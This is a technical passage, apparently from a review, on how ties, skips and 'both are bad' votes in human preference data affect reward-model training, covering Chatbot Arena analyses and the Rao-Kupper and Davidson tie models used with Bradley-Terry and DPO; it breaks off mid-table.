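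Leaving a pair out also has a drawback, especially if the developers chose it for a reason. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once and mostly showed contractors the pairs on which those models' predictions varied most. Each "can't tell" therefore usually removed a comparison for which the predicted rewards were uncertain. For the Atari games, they instructed contractors to "minimize responding 'can't tell' unless you truly are confused".

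The pendulum instructions also told contractors to prefer a clip with a visible pendulum that hadn't fallen over one in which the pendulum was out of sight. This turned some potential skips into labels that favoured staying on screen. If contractors had skipped every such pair, the reward model would have had no direct evidence about what happens off screen, and the robot might have learned to move out of view.

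### What a draw on Chatbot Arena means

Two analyses of Chatbot Arena votes seem to reach different conclusions about whether a draw means two models are close in strength. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that draws mostly reflect the query. Rating systems such as Elo treat a draw as a sign of equal strength and move the two models' ratings closer together. Tang and colleagues ran four rating systems on three datasets, with and without updating ratings after draws. Ignoring draws improved predictions of the next vote in 11 of the 12 combinations, even though the systems still had to predict draws. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference. The gains were small. Elo had the largest average gain, and its accuracy on a dataset of search tools rose from 43.9% to 45.0%.

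They then had GPT-4.1 score 3,000 queries from their main dataset of 106,000 votes for difficulty and subjectivity, each from 0 to 5. Draws were 37% more likely on queries with a difficulty of 0 (risk ratio 1.37) and 35% more likely on those with a subjectivity of 0 (risk ratio 1.35). Most other scores made no significant difference, although the most subjective queries produced fewer draws. The difference between the two models' ratings was hardly related to draws, except in the tenth of votes with the largest differences, where draws were 4% to 11% less likely (risk ratios 0.89 to 0.96).

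Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found a much stronger link between ties and closeness. The study covered 34 pairs of models, each with at least 200 decisive votes (votes that name a winner), and measured each pair's margin as how far the winner's share of decisive votes was above 50%. Ties were more common when the margin was smaller, with a correlation of −0.575, though with so few pairs the 95% interval runs from about −0.76 to −0.29. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all pairs and 21.1% where the winner took 60% of decisive votes or less, but only six pairs were that close.

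The findings disagree partly because they use different units of analysis. Whether a single vote is a tie depends heavily on the query, since a strong model and a weak one can both name the capital of France. Lee averaged over hundreds of queries for each pair of models, which removes most of this variation and makes ties look more strongly linked to how closely matched the models are. Judging by the spread of his tie rates, the same relationship would give a correlation of only about −0.15 across single votes.

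This can't be the whole explanation, because Tang and colleagues also averaged. Each tenth of their main dataset contains over 10,000 votes, enough to reveal a near doubling of the tie rate like the one Lee found. But their models were more evenly matched. In their main dataset, the ratings predicted the winner of a decisive vote only about 61% of the time, whereas in Lee's median pair the stronger model won 82% of decisive votes. Tang and colleagues may therefore have compared close pairs with only slightly less close ones, while Lee's comparison included lopsided pairs.

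The two analyses probably also count different votes. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, counted ties and "both are bad" votes separately. Of nearly 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes, 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". The combined 35.7% is in line with the 30% to 40% of draws in Tang and colleagues' datasets, so their draws probably include both. Lee's median of 11.4% looks more like ties alone, although he doesn't say how he treated "both are bad" votes on Chatbot Arena.

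Counting ties and "both are bad" votes together can hide the link between ties and how close the models are. Suppose voters call a tie 21% of the time when the models are close and 11% when they aren't, and vote "both are bad" 17% of the time in either case. Ties are then 1.9 times as common between close models, but the two kinds of vote combined are only 1.4 times as common.

The link between draws and easy queries is not a reason to distrust tie labels when training a reward model. Tang and colleagues wanted to measure how strong the models were, whereas a reward model scores individual responses. If two models of very different strength both answer an easy question correctly, their responses are nearly equal in quality, so a tie is the right label.

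### "Both are bad" can hide a preference

Chen and colleagues also show that people use the two buttons differently. They analysed 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that didn't change between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties stayed flat. Controlling for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts barely reduced this increase. The increase also appeared among votes from the same network address, which suggests individual voters became harder to please.

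The additional "both are bad" votes replaced decisive votes, so many of these voters could probably have picked a winner. In Chen and colleagues' model, a voter rejects both answers when the better one falls below some minimum standard, however far apart the two are. A voter can therefore reject both a useless answer and a mediocre one, even though the mediocre one is clearly better.

Treating "both are bad" votes as ties would make the models look closer than they are. Throughout 2024, the stronger model won about 66.5% of decisive votes, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. Suppose this rise reduced decisive votes for one pair of models from 64% to 50% of all votes. If every other vote counts as half a win for each model, the fitted gap falls from 0.43 to 0.33, although voters prefer the stronger model as much as before. In a reward model's training data, the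 same treatment would shrink the gap between a mediocre response and a useless one.

Discarding the "both are bad" votes avoids this error but loses the hidden preferences. It would also have removed more data over time. In the 14 pairs of models with many votes in both years, the share of these votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

### Why discarded skips aren't a random sample

Raters skip the pairs they find hard to judge, and those pairs may follow different patterns from the ones they label. Discarding the skips may therefore skew the dataset, rather than only making it smaller as it would if raters skipped at random.

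Suppose developers collect 600 everyday pairs and 400 technical ones, and in every pair one response is longer. In everyday pairs the longer response is better 70% of the time, because it includes more useful detail. In technical pairs it is better only 40% of the time, because a longer answer has more room for mistakes. Raters judge the everyday pairs perfectly and skip all the technical ones because they can't check them.

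| | Everyday pairs | Technical pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs collected | 600 | 400 |
| Pairs judged | 600 | 0 |
| Longer response is really better | 70% | 40% |
| Reward model's prediction, if it sees only length | 70% | 70% |

A reward model whose only input is length learns a bonus of 0.85 for the longer response and applies it to technical questions too. It scores the longer response higher in every technical pair, which is wrong for 60% of them, even though every training label was correct. Testing on held-out labels won't reveal the problem, because raters skipped the technical pairs there too. A real reward model takes the text as input and might treat technical questions differently, but its comparison data would contain no evidence of how preferences differ on them.

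A few technical labels would help, but not much. If raters judged 40 of the 400 technical pairs, developers could count each label ten times to restore the original balance. The true log-odds that the longer response is better in technical pairs are −0.41, but an estimate from 40 pairs would have a standard error of about 0.32, compared with 0.10 from all 400. Counting each label ten times doesn't reduce that error.

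This correction also assumes that the 40 judged pairs resemble the 360 skipped ones, which is unlikely. Raters without technical knowledge can still judge a pair where one answer breaks off mid-sentence, but they will skip a pair where the only mistake is a wrong sign in a formula. The reward model then learns that technical answers should be complete but learns nothing about formulas, however much weight the developers give the judged pairs.

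Recording the skips as ties isn't a reliable fix either. In the example, a reward model that can recognise technical questions would then predict that the longer response wins 50% of technical pairs, which is closer to the true 40% than the 70% it would otherwise predict. But if longer responses were better just as often in technical pairs as in everyday ones, the false ties would hide a real pattern. In the drug interaction case, they would teach the reward model that a dangerous answer is as good as a safe one.

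On Chatbot Arena, discarding votes that reject both answers seems to skew the data only mildly toward easy prompts. According to Chen and colleagues' figures, voters rejected both answers to 14.7% of easy, single-turn English prompts and about 19.2% of other English prompts. Discarding those votes would raise the share of easy prompts from 44% to 45%. But these voters wrote their own prompts, so they usually knew something about the subject, and people who couldn't tell which answer was better may have left without voting.

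*Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that as people use language models for more purposes, their prompts may cover topics that hired raters don't know, and that the users themselves are better placed to judge the answers. Because companies can't supervise users as they can contractors, the paper proposes estimating how attentive each user is from their pattern of preferences.

Giving each pair to several raters also reduces the loss. If one rater in five can judge a technical pair, the pair is lost 80% of the time with one rater and 33% of the time with five. The remaining labels come from raters who felt able to judge. In HelpSteer2-Preference, which used several raters per pair, under 10% of pairs ended up with fewer than three usable labels because raters skipped them or found neither response valid.

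Automatic filters can cause similar selection. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a process that uses language models and reward models to select which pairs to keep. It cautions that not all the discarded pairs are incorrect or useless, because those models have their own biases.

### Whether to offer an opt-out

Wang and colleagues left out a tie option to reduce what they call "sitting-on-the-fence behavior". Forcing a choice may well make raters examine each pair more closely, but Wang and colleagues didn't test the same pairs with a tie option, so they can't show that it did.

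Forcing raters to choose also hid some ties. In about 7.6% of their written explanations, raters didn't say that one response was better. Wang and colleagues excluded these explanations from the published set because they didn't fit the standard format. In some of them, the rater had called the two responses equal, so the forced preference could stay in the data after the explanation contradicting it was removed.

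Calling a tie to save effort loses much more information on a clear pair than on a close one. By Lee's formula, a 90% chance of detecting a preference at the usual 5% significance level takes about $2.63/\delta^2$ votes, where $\delta$ is the preferred response's share of the votes minus one half. That is 263 votes if careful raters pick the better response 60% of the time, and 29 if they pick it 80% of the time. A vote on the closer pair thus carries about a ninth as much information, so calling it a tie loses little. Developers could measure how often raters call ties on clear pairs by including some pairs with an obvious winner and counting the ties.

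Forced votes on close pairs can also do harm if raters share a habit. Wang and colleagues averaged each pair's labels and dropped pairs that averaged 0 from the training data, so a slight preference survived only if the three most similar labels agreed on the winner. Suppose two responses are equally good, and each of three raters has a 60% chance of choosing the longer one. All three choose the longer response 21.6% of the time and the shorter one 6.4% of the time, so the longer response wins 77% of the pairs that survive. Requiring agreement removes random disagreement but makes a shared preference for length look stronger. A tie option could keep some of these votes out of the data.

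Survey research offers some support for letting raters opt out. Ghafouri and colleagues review evidence that people answer questions they have no opinion on, either to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, were only weakly related. Ghafouri and colleagues also cite work by the survey researcher Jon Krosnick reporting that adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changes the distribution of answers.

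A large change shows that the format matters, but not that everyone who chose "I don't know" had no opinion. Some could have formed one with a little more thought, which worries Wang and colleagues. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that comparing two concrete responses can be easier than answering a survey question about abstract preferences. They expect answers given without a real opinion to be more of a problem when raters judge contested values than when one response is clearly better.

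A tie option would help most if raters go by length only when undecided, and less if length influences them equally on every pair. If raters only make random errors, developers would lose some weak but unbiased evidence about quality by adding a tie option.

Chen and colleagues suggest requiring raters to choose one answer in every comparison and to judge separately whether the answers are acceptable. This would recover the preferences of raters who would otherwise vote "both are bad", but it would also record guesses as preferences. Asking raters whether they were able to check the content would help identify the guesses. Developers could then send those pairs to a specialist instead of deleting them or treating them as ties.

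## Bradley-Terry models with a tie outcome

The Bradley-Terry model has only two outcomes, so a developer who has collected tie labels must discard them, count each one as half a vote for each response, or use a model with a third outcome. Statisticians proposed two such models in 1967 and 1970. Both treat a tie as a sign that the two responses are close, although raters also choose a tie for other reasons.

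### A threshold for seeing a difference

In the Bradley-Terry model, a rater acts as if they perceive the reward gap, $d = r_A - r_B$, plus a random error, and pick A whenever the sum is positive. If the error follows a standard logistic distribution, the rater picks A with probability $\sigma(d)$.

The statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper (1967) objected that some judges can't perceive small differences. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, describe how Rao and Kupper added a threshold, $\alpha$. The rater picks A if the perceived gap is above $\alpha$, picks B if it is below $-\alpha$, and calls a tie if it lies in between. This gives

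$$P(A) = \sigma(d-\alpha), \qquad P(B) = \sigma(-d-\alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - P(A) - P(B).$$

Papers usually report the parameter $\theta = e^{\alpha}$ instead of the threshold. In terms of $\theta$, the model is

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+\theta e^{r_B}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\theta^2-1)\,e^{r_A}e^{r_B}}{(e^{r_A}+\theta e^{r_B})(e^{r_B}+\theta e^{r_A})}.$$

With $\theta = 1$ the threshold is zero, so ties never happen and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. With $\theta = 3$ the threshold is 1.10. The undecided rater in the psychophysics example also fits this model, with a threshold of 1, if the rater has a tie button and always uses it when undecided.

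### Davidson's model

Roger Davidson (1970) started from two requirements instead of a theory of perception. He wanted the ratio of the two win probabilities to equal the ratio of the two strengths, $e^{r_A}/e^{r_B}$, and he wanted the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the win probabilities. In terms of the reward gap, these requirements lead to

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{d/2}}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+2\nu}, \qquad P(B) = \frac{e^{-d/2}}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+2\nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+2\nu},$$

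where a larger $\nu$ means more ties. Some papers, such as *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), write the model without the 2 in front of $\nu$, so their parameter is twice as large for the same tie rate.

At $\nu = 1$, the model behaves as if the rater privately cast two independent Bradley-Terry votes, each based on half the reward gap, and named a winner only if both agreed. At a gap of 2, each vote goes to A with probability $\sigma(1)$, or 73%. Both votes go to A 53% of the time, both go to B 7% of the time, and they split, giving a tie, 39% of the time.

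| Gap in favour of A | Rao-Kupper ($\theta=3$): A wins / tie / B wins | Davidson ($\nu=1$): A wins / tie / B wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% / 50% / 25% | 25% / 50% / 25% |
| 1 | 48% / 42% / 11% | 39% / 47% / 14% |
| 2 | 71% / 25% / 4% | 53% / 39% / 7% |
| 4 | 95% / 5% / 1% | 78% / 21% / 1% |

With these parameters, the two models predict the same tie rate for equally good responses and differ most when one response is clearly better. At a gap of 4, Davidson's model predicts ties on about a fifth of pairs, and Rao and Kupper's predicts them on a twentieth. Researchers could therefore compare the models by counting ties on pairs with an obvious winner.

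Lee's Chatbot Arena votes allow a rough comparison of the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models. When fitted to his median tie rate and the stronger chatbot's median share of decisive votes, the Rao-Kupper model predicts at most 17% ties and the Davidson model at most 14%, even for evenly matched chatbots. Lee found 21.1% ties among the closest pairs, which is above both limits but nearer to Rao-Kupper's. However, that figure comes from only six pairs, and each pair's tie rate averages over many different prompts.

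### What dropping ties does to the rewards

Discarding ties is harmless to the size of the gaps if raters follow Davidson's model. Among the votes that name a winner, the odds of A are

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{e^{d/2}}{e^{-d/2}} = e^{d},$$

exactly as in the Bradley-Terry model. A developer who trains on these votes alone recovers the right gap.

Under the Rao-Kupper model, the same odds are

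$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = e^{d}\cdot\frac{1+\theta e^{d}}{\theta+e^{d}},$$

which is larger than $e^{d}$ whenever A is better. At a gap of 2 and $\theta = 3$, A wins 71.1% of the time and B wins 4.3%. The odds are 16.5 to 1, and a Bradley-Terry model trained on the decisive votes reads them as a gap of 2.8. The exaggeration arises because the threshold removes most of the weaker response's lucky wins. Without a threshold, B would win 12% of the time, so B loses almost two thirds of its wins, while A loses only a fifth.

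Counting each tie as half a vote for each response shrinks the fitted reward gap. Forcing the rater to choose does the same if the rater tosses a coin whenever they would have called a tie. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) prove in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* that, under the Rao-Kupper model, these coin tosses shrink the fitted gap by up to $\log\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$, which is 0.51 at $\theta = 3$.

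| True gap | Rao-Kupper raters, ties dropped | Rao-Kupper raters, ties split evenly | Davidson raters, ties dropped | Davidson raters, ties split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

None of these errors changes which response in a pair scores higher. Halving every gap, as in the last column, has the same effect on reinforcement learning as doubling the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which developers tune anyway. In the second column, small gaps grow by almost half and large ones by about a quarter. If A is better than B by 1 and B is better than C by 1, the decisive votes imply gaps of 1.47 for each of those pairs but 2.80 for A against C. No set of rewards fits all three gaps, so the reward model can only fit them approximately.

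Dropping ties also wastes information, especially on pairs where one response is clearly better. At a true gap of 0, a tie gives no information about which response is better. At a gap of 2, if Davidson's model is right and the developer knows $\nu$, ties provide about 35% of the information about the size of the gap. A developer who discards them needs about one and a half times as many comparisons for the same precision.

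These results assume that raters weigh quality and length the same way when they call a tie as they do on other pairs, and that raters who are forced to choose break ties at random. If they break ties in favour of the longer response, forced choice shrinks the gaps in quality and adds a bonus for length, which the correction for random tie-breaking doesn't remove.

### What a tie label teaches

A tie label pulls the two rewards together. To see how strongly, take the logarithm of the Rao-Kupper tie probability, which is a constant plus $\log\sigma(d-\alpha)+\log\sigma(-d-\alpha)$, and differentiate it with respect to the gap:

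$$\frac{\partial \log P(\text{tie})}{\partial d} = \sigma(\alpha-d)-\sigma(\alpha+d) = P(B)-P(A).$$

The result is negative when A scores higher and positive when B scores higher, so training narrows the gap in both cases. It is zero when the scores are equal. In both Davidson's model and the Bradley-Terry model with ties counted as half votes, the gradient is half the difference between the two win probabilities.

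The next table shows how strongly a tie label pulls the two scores together when the reward model scores A higher than B by 2, and how strongly a label of "A won" pushes them apart.

| Model | Pull from a tie | Push from a win for A | Wins needed to offset one tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, ties as half votes | 0.38 | 0.12 | 3.2 |
| Rao-Kupper, $\theta=3$ | 0.67 | 0.29 | 2.3 |
| Davidson, $\nu=1$ | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.9 |

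A mistaken tie therefore distorts the learned rewards most when developers count it as half a vote for each response. The other two models assign some probability to ties at a gap of 2, so a single tie is weaker evidence that the gap is wrong.

Training on a tie brings the two scores closer by changing whatever made them differ. Suppose the reward model adds 0.5 for every 100 words, and two responses differ only in that one is 200 words longer. The model scores the longer one higher by 1. If a rater labels the pair a tie, training reduces the reward for length but doesn't change the reward for accuracy, because the two responses are equally accurate.

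*TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where a tie label would matter. It comes from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which the language model GPT-4 scored the responses. Two answers to a question about the dancer Ninette de Valois give the same facts in a different order, and GPT-4 scored both 8.5. One ends with "Confidence: 95%", and the version of the dataset used for training records it as preferred. A model trained on this label learns, if anything, to reward the statement of confidence. A tie label would penalise any reward the model already gave that statement.

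A tie label can just as easily penalise real quality, as when a rater calls the Paris pair a tie because they can't check the date. It can also leave a bad habit, such as rewarding length, unchanged. If one response is longer and the other more accurate, and the model's rewards for length and accuracy exactly cancel, the reward gap is zero and the label changes neither reward.

If raters who are forced to choose do so at random, their votes have the same average effect as counting each tie as half a vote for each response. When the two rewards differ by 2, half of the random votes push them apart with a strength of 0.12 and half pull them together with a strength of 0.88, for an average pull together of 0.38. A tie option makes more difference if raters who are forced to choose favour the longer response, because those votes add a bonus for length to the reward, while ties on the same pairs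 pull that bonus towards zero.

*EditReward* (2025), a paper on image editing, proposes turning each tie into two training examples with opposite winners. It argues that images that tie overall often have opposite strengths, such as better image quality in one and closer adherence to the instruction in the other. If the reward model gives each image a single reward, the two examples together are equivalent to counting the tie as half a win for each image, with double weight. The model can't learn from them which image has which strength.

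### How often equal responses should tie

Under the Rao-Kupper model, two responses with equal rewards tie with probability $(\theta-1)/(\theta+1)$. A developer can estimate $\theta$ from the labels, but several papers on reward learning set it by hand to very different values.

Chen, Yang and colleagues assumed that equal responses tie half the time, which gives $\theta = 3$ and $\nu = 1$. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *Reward Lightning* set $\theta$ to 5, as did Liu, Ge and Zhu in their main experiments. At that value, equal responses tie 67% of the time. Guo and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5, which implies a tie rate of 24% for equal responses. They report that their results changed little for thresholds between 0.1 and 0.8.

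A value of $\theta$ estimated from human votes can be much lower. In *XFlow* (2026), readers compared outlines of lesions on chest X-rays and called a tie in 9.9% of comparisons. The fitted $\theta$ was 1.24, which implies that two equally good outlines would tie 11% of the time. X-ray outlines may produce fewer ties than chatbot answers, but 11% is far below 67%.

Setting $\theta$ too high exaggerates the estimated gaps between responses. Suppose people compare responses A and B 100 times, and A wins 60, B wins 30 and 10 are ties. Fitting a Rao-Kupper model with $\theta$ estimated from these data gives $\theta = 1.25$ and a gap of 0.63. Fixing $\theta$ at 5 raises the best-fitting gap to 1.43, because at that value most comparisons between closely matched responses should end in ties, and 90 of these 100 did not.

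A fixed threshold $\alpha$ changes the loss even when the data contain no ties. The loss on a win becomes $-\log\sigma(d-\alpha)$, so the gap $d$ must be larger by $\alpha$ to give the same loss as without the threshold. An improvement from a tie model may therefore come from the threshold and not from the ties, so a fair experiment has to train the same model with and without the ties.

### Training on constructed ties

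Most of the training experiments use ties that no human rater declared. Many also use direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that adjusts the language model from the comparisons without training a separate reward model. DPO defines the reward of a response as

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)},$$

plus a constant that is the same for every response to a prompt, and puts the gap between two such rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula. Replacing that formula with the Rao-Kupper or Davidson version lets DPO learn from ties.

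Chen, Yang and colleagues constructed tied pairs for translation and summarization. For translation, they generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure that compares a translation with a reference. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. The Chinese-to-English experiment had about 16,000 pairs of each kind. For summarization, they trained a model with ordinary DPO and treated the pair with the smallest gap for each prompt as a tie.

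Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO as wins for the response with the slightly higher score produced models that translated worse than models trained on the clear pairs alone, at nearly every distance from the starting model. Models trained on the same clear and tied pairs with the Rao-Kupper or Davidson formula translated about as well as those trained on the clear pairs alone, and they stayed closer to the starting model.

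The researchers also tested the models on 3,980 clear and 3,980 tied pairs held out of training. The table gives the results for $\beta = 0.1$. The accuracies in the last row use the Davidson formula to decide whether a pair is tied, and the others use the Rao-Kupper formula.

| Training | Average gap on clear pairs | Standard deviation of gaps on tied pairs | Clear pairs identified | Tied pairs identified |
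|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs only | 8.2 | 13.2 | 87.1% | 33.1% |
| Ties labelled as wins | 2.4 | 4.8 | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| Rao-Kupper ties | 2.9 | 1.3 | 74.5% | 71.7% |
| Davidson ties | 4.6 | 2.0 | 79.6% | 67.9% |

Labelling ties as wins shrank the gaps on tied pairs, but it shrank the gaps on clear pairs even more, so the spread on tied pairs rose from 1.6 to 2.0 times the average clear gap. With either tie formula, it fell to less than half the average clear gap. The tie labels therefore taught the model to separate the two kinds of pair, rather than only rescaling the rewards. The harm from the nearly random win labels on ties didn't average out, perhaps because each pair had only one label and, in the translation data, half of all pairs were ties.

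In the translation experiment, BLEURT scores were used both to label ties and to measure success, so the experiment can't show whether human tie votes would help. A person might call two translations equal when their BLEURT scores are far apart, or see a serious error in one of two translations with matching scores.

To find ties, Liu, Ge and Zhu asked the language models Llama 3 and Qwen2 whether the two responses in each pair of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama marked 847 as ties and Qwen marked 3,553. The researchers then trained models on sets with different shares of ties, using either ordinary DPO with the original human winners or a DPO loss with a Rao-Kupper tie outcome. The language model that hadn't labelled the ties judged the results.

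The version with a tie outcome won more often as the share of ties rose, and it won well over half the comparisons when the training set contained only ties. The researchers conclude that tied samples improve the learned reward. With ties alone, however, it most likely won because the forced human choices on those pairs made the ordinary DPO model worse. DPO training normally begins with $\pi = \pi_{\text{start}}$, so every reward gap starts at zero, where the gradient from a tie label is also zero, and a model trained only on ties does not change.

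This result is still informative about close pairs, because the original winners came from people who had to choose, and training on their choices seems to have made the model worse, as judged by another language model. It doesn't show whether the choices were random or followed a cue, because the researchers didn't compare the winners' length or style with the losers'.

When data has no tie labels, coin tosses shrink the learned reward gap. Liu, Ge and Zhu also tried to correct this by adding the missing part of the gap inside the loss. With a small model, accuracy on held-out preferences rose from 53.3% to 60.4% at $\theta = 5$. All the reported accuracies for this test are multiples of 1/240, so the test set may have had only 240 pairs. If so, the standard error on the difference would be about 4.5 points, or less if the two models tended to make the same mistakes. With a larger model,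 the corrected version won 55.8% of decided comparisons with Llama as the judge and 53.7% with Qwen.

Language models can also supply the ties during training. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a system that holds tournaments between a language model's arguments on moral questions, estimates each argument's strength with the Rao-Kupper model and uses the strengths as rewards. The researchers still subtract a separate length penalty. Allowing ties doesn't remove a preference for longer arguments if the judge keeps picking the longer one.

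### Flattening the rewards of good videos

*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) derives ties from judgments of single videos. Annotators watched one generated video at a time and marked it pass or fail, for example on whether bodies looked deformed. The researchers then paired videos from different prompts, counting a pass as better than a fail and two passes as a tie. Five annotators agreed on 77% of the single-video judgments and 55% of comparisons between two videos, so the method partly avoids the disagreement that close pairs produce.

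Lian and colleagues were worried about what a reward model learns when every training pair has a winner. Such pairs teach it to score good videos above bad ones but don't limit how much the scores of good videos can differ. If the model gives very high scores to good videos that share some irrelevant feature, a video generator trained on those scores will learn to produce that feature. Labelling pairs of good videos as ties penalises any difference in reward between them, whatever feature caused it.

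They trained one reward model on 350,000 pairs of a pass and a fail. A second also used 150,000 pairs of passes, counted as half votes. A third used a separate tie outcome instead and added 150,000 pairs of fails. They then used each reward model to train the same video generator. The table gives the reward models' accuracy and two automatic scores for the generator's videos, one for how realistic the people looked and one for the quality of the motion. The motion score came from the reward model built by Liu, Liu and colleagues.

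| Training pairs | Reward model accuracy | Realism of people | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator before training | – | 0.843 | −0.10 |
| No ties | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.17 |
| Two passes tied, as half votes | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.33 |
| Two passes or two fails tied, with a tie outcome | 77.8% | 0.870 | 0.07 |

Ties between passing videos made almost no difference to accuracy but improved the generator's videos on both scores. Accuracy measures only whether good videos score above bad ones, so it doesn't reveal when a few good videos have inflated rewards, but training pushes the generator toward videos like them. The training method divides each reward by the spread of rewards among videos for the same prompt, so shrinking all the gaps between rewards in the same proportion would have changed little. The gain more likely came from removing outliers.

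The comparison with the third model is less useful because both the formula and the data changed. Lian and colleagues blame the pairs in which both videos failed, since one can be far worse than the other. This explanation is plausible and resembles the problem with treating "both are bad" votes as ties on Chatbot Arena. To test it, they would have had to train the tie outcome only on pairs in which both videos passed.

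Two videos that both pass may also differ in quality. Lian and colleagues recommend pairing them as ties only when "pass" means that a fault is absent, not when it means that the video meets some quality threshold. For text, two answers with no factual errors would make a good tie if the reward model is meant to judge only accuracy. If one were much longer, the tie label would teach the model to ignore length. The label would be a mistake for a model meant to judge overall helpfulness, since one answer might be far more useful.

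### Training on people's tie votes

Liu, Liu and colleagues collected ties directly from people. They generated 108,000 videos with 12 models and hired professional annotators to compare them in 182,000 pairs. For each pair, the annotators chose A, B or a tie on visual quality, motion and how well the video matched the prompt. The researchers trained one reward model, VideoReward, with the Rao-Kupper loss and another with the Bradley-Terry loss, with otherwise identical settings.

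On held-out prompts, the Bradley-Terry model often gave substantially different scores to videos that people had called equal, whereas VideoReward kept most of those differences near zero and preserved large differences between clear winners and losers. Because the prompts were new, VideoReward must have learned something general about which videos people find equal. This is the best evidence here that human tie votes are predictable from the content and aren't just a sign of tired annotators. The result doesn't identify which features the Bradley-Terry model used to separate the tied videos, so we can't tell from it whether ties corrected a bias towards a surface cue. *Reward Lightning* also uses VideoReward's loss on human choices between videos.

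A reward model trained on ties still scores almost every pair as having a winner, because two rewards are rarely identical. *IsoVRBench* (2026) tested nine video reward models. VideoReward produced a winner for every pair and was right in 73.6% of them. VisionReward, which produced ties in 21% of pairs, ranks seventh if ties count as errors and second if they are excluded. These ties come from the models rather than from raters, but anyone comparing reward models must also decide whether to drop them.

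Guo and colleagues ran the only text experiment here that uses people's tie votes. They trained the language model Mistral-7B on Chatbot Arena votes and on UltraFeedback, where two responses count as tied if GPT-4 gave them the same score. Their method, TODO, is DPO with a Rao-Kupper tie outcome. The table shows how often each trained model gave the preferred response the higher reward in held-out pairs.

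| Training data | Who judged the ties | DPO | TODO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, no ties | – | 76.4% | 77.2% |
| UltraFeedback, 20% ties | GPT-4 | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| Chatbot Arena, no ties | – | 77.5% | 76.8% |
| Chatbot Arena, 17% ties | People | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Human ties raised TODO's accuracy by 1.7 points, whereas GPT-4's ties lowered it by 0.8. Ordinary DPO, which had to treat ties as wins, got worse on both datasets. This pattern would be expected if human ties carry information that is lost when a pair is forced to have a winner. But any single change could be chance. Guo and colleagues describe a test set of 1,500 pairs for UltraFeedback, and at that size each figure has a standard error of about 1.1 points.

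In their main UltraFeedback experiments, every training set had 20,000 pairs, so each tie replaced a pair with a clear winner. If they built the sets in the table the same way, the fall in accuracy on UltraFeedback may come from having fewer clear preferences. A developer who already has both kinds of label must instead choose between keeping the ties and discarding them.

Other results suggest that the threshold helped more than the ties. On six standard tests of language understanding and reasoning, Mistral-7B averaged 66.2 after DPO without ties and 71.0 after TODO without ties. Adding 10% or 20% of GPT-4's ties left TODO's average at 71.1 and 71.2, and 30% lowered it to 67.4. DPO's average moved erratically, from 66.2 without ties to 70.8 with 20% ties and 65.6 with 30%, so some of the difference between the methods may be variation between training runs. With Llama 3, all the averages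 for both methods lay between 70.4 and 71.1, and the model scored 71.1 before training with either method.

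## Graded preference strength, margins and the filtering of weak preferences

Without a tie button, a rater who finds two responses nearly equal can still mark the preference as slight. Developers can make slight preferences count for less in training, or leave them out. Either step makes sense if slight preferences are mostly noise. But if raters express some of them by picking the longer response, the effect of either step depends on whether length also sways strong preferences.

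### Three ways to use the strength of a preference

The plain Bradley-Terry loss is $-\log\sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the reward gap in favour of the chosen response. It treats "slightly better" and "much better" alike. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, subtracted a margin $m$ from the gap. Wang and colleagues instead multiplied the whole loss by a weight $w$, which they call scaling. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, replaced the winner with a soft target $p$, the share of people who would prefer that response. The three losses are

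$$-\log\sigma(d-m), \qquad -w\log\sigma(d), \qquad -p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-d).$$

A margin changes the loss on a win in the same way as the Rao-Kupper threshold, except that stronger labels get larger margins. Giving a pair a weight of 3 has the same effect as including it in the dataset three times. A soft target of 75% has the same effect as including the pair four times with a weight of a quarter each, with three copies labeled in favor of the chosen response and one against.

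Suppose the reward model already scores the chosen response 1 point higher than the rejected one. The table shows the loss for a "slightly better" label and a "much better" label, and how strongly each label pushes the two scores further apart. The margins and weights are both 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better", as in Wang and colleagues' work. The soft targets are 75% and 100%, respectively.

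| Training loss | "Slightly better": loss | "Slightly better": push | "Much better": loss | "Much better": push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
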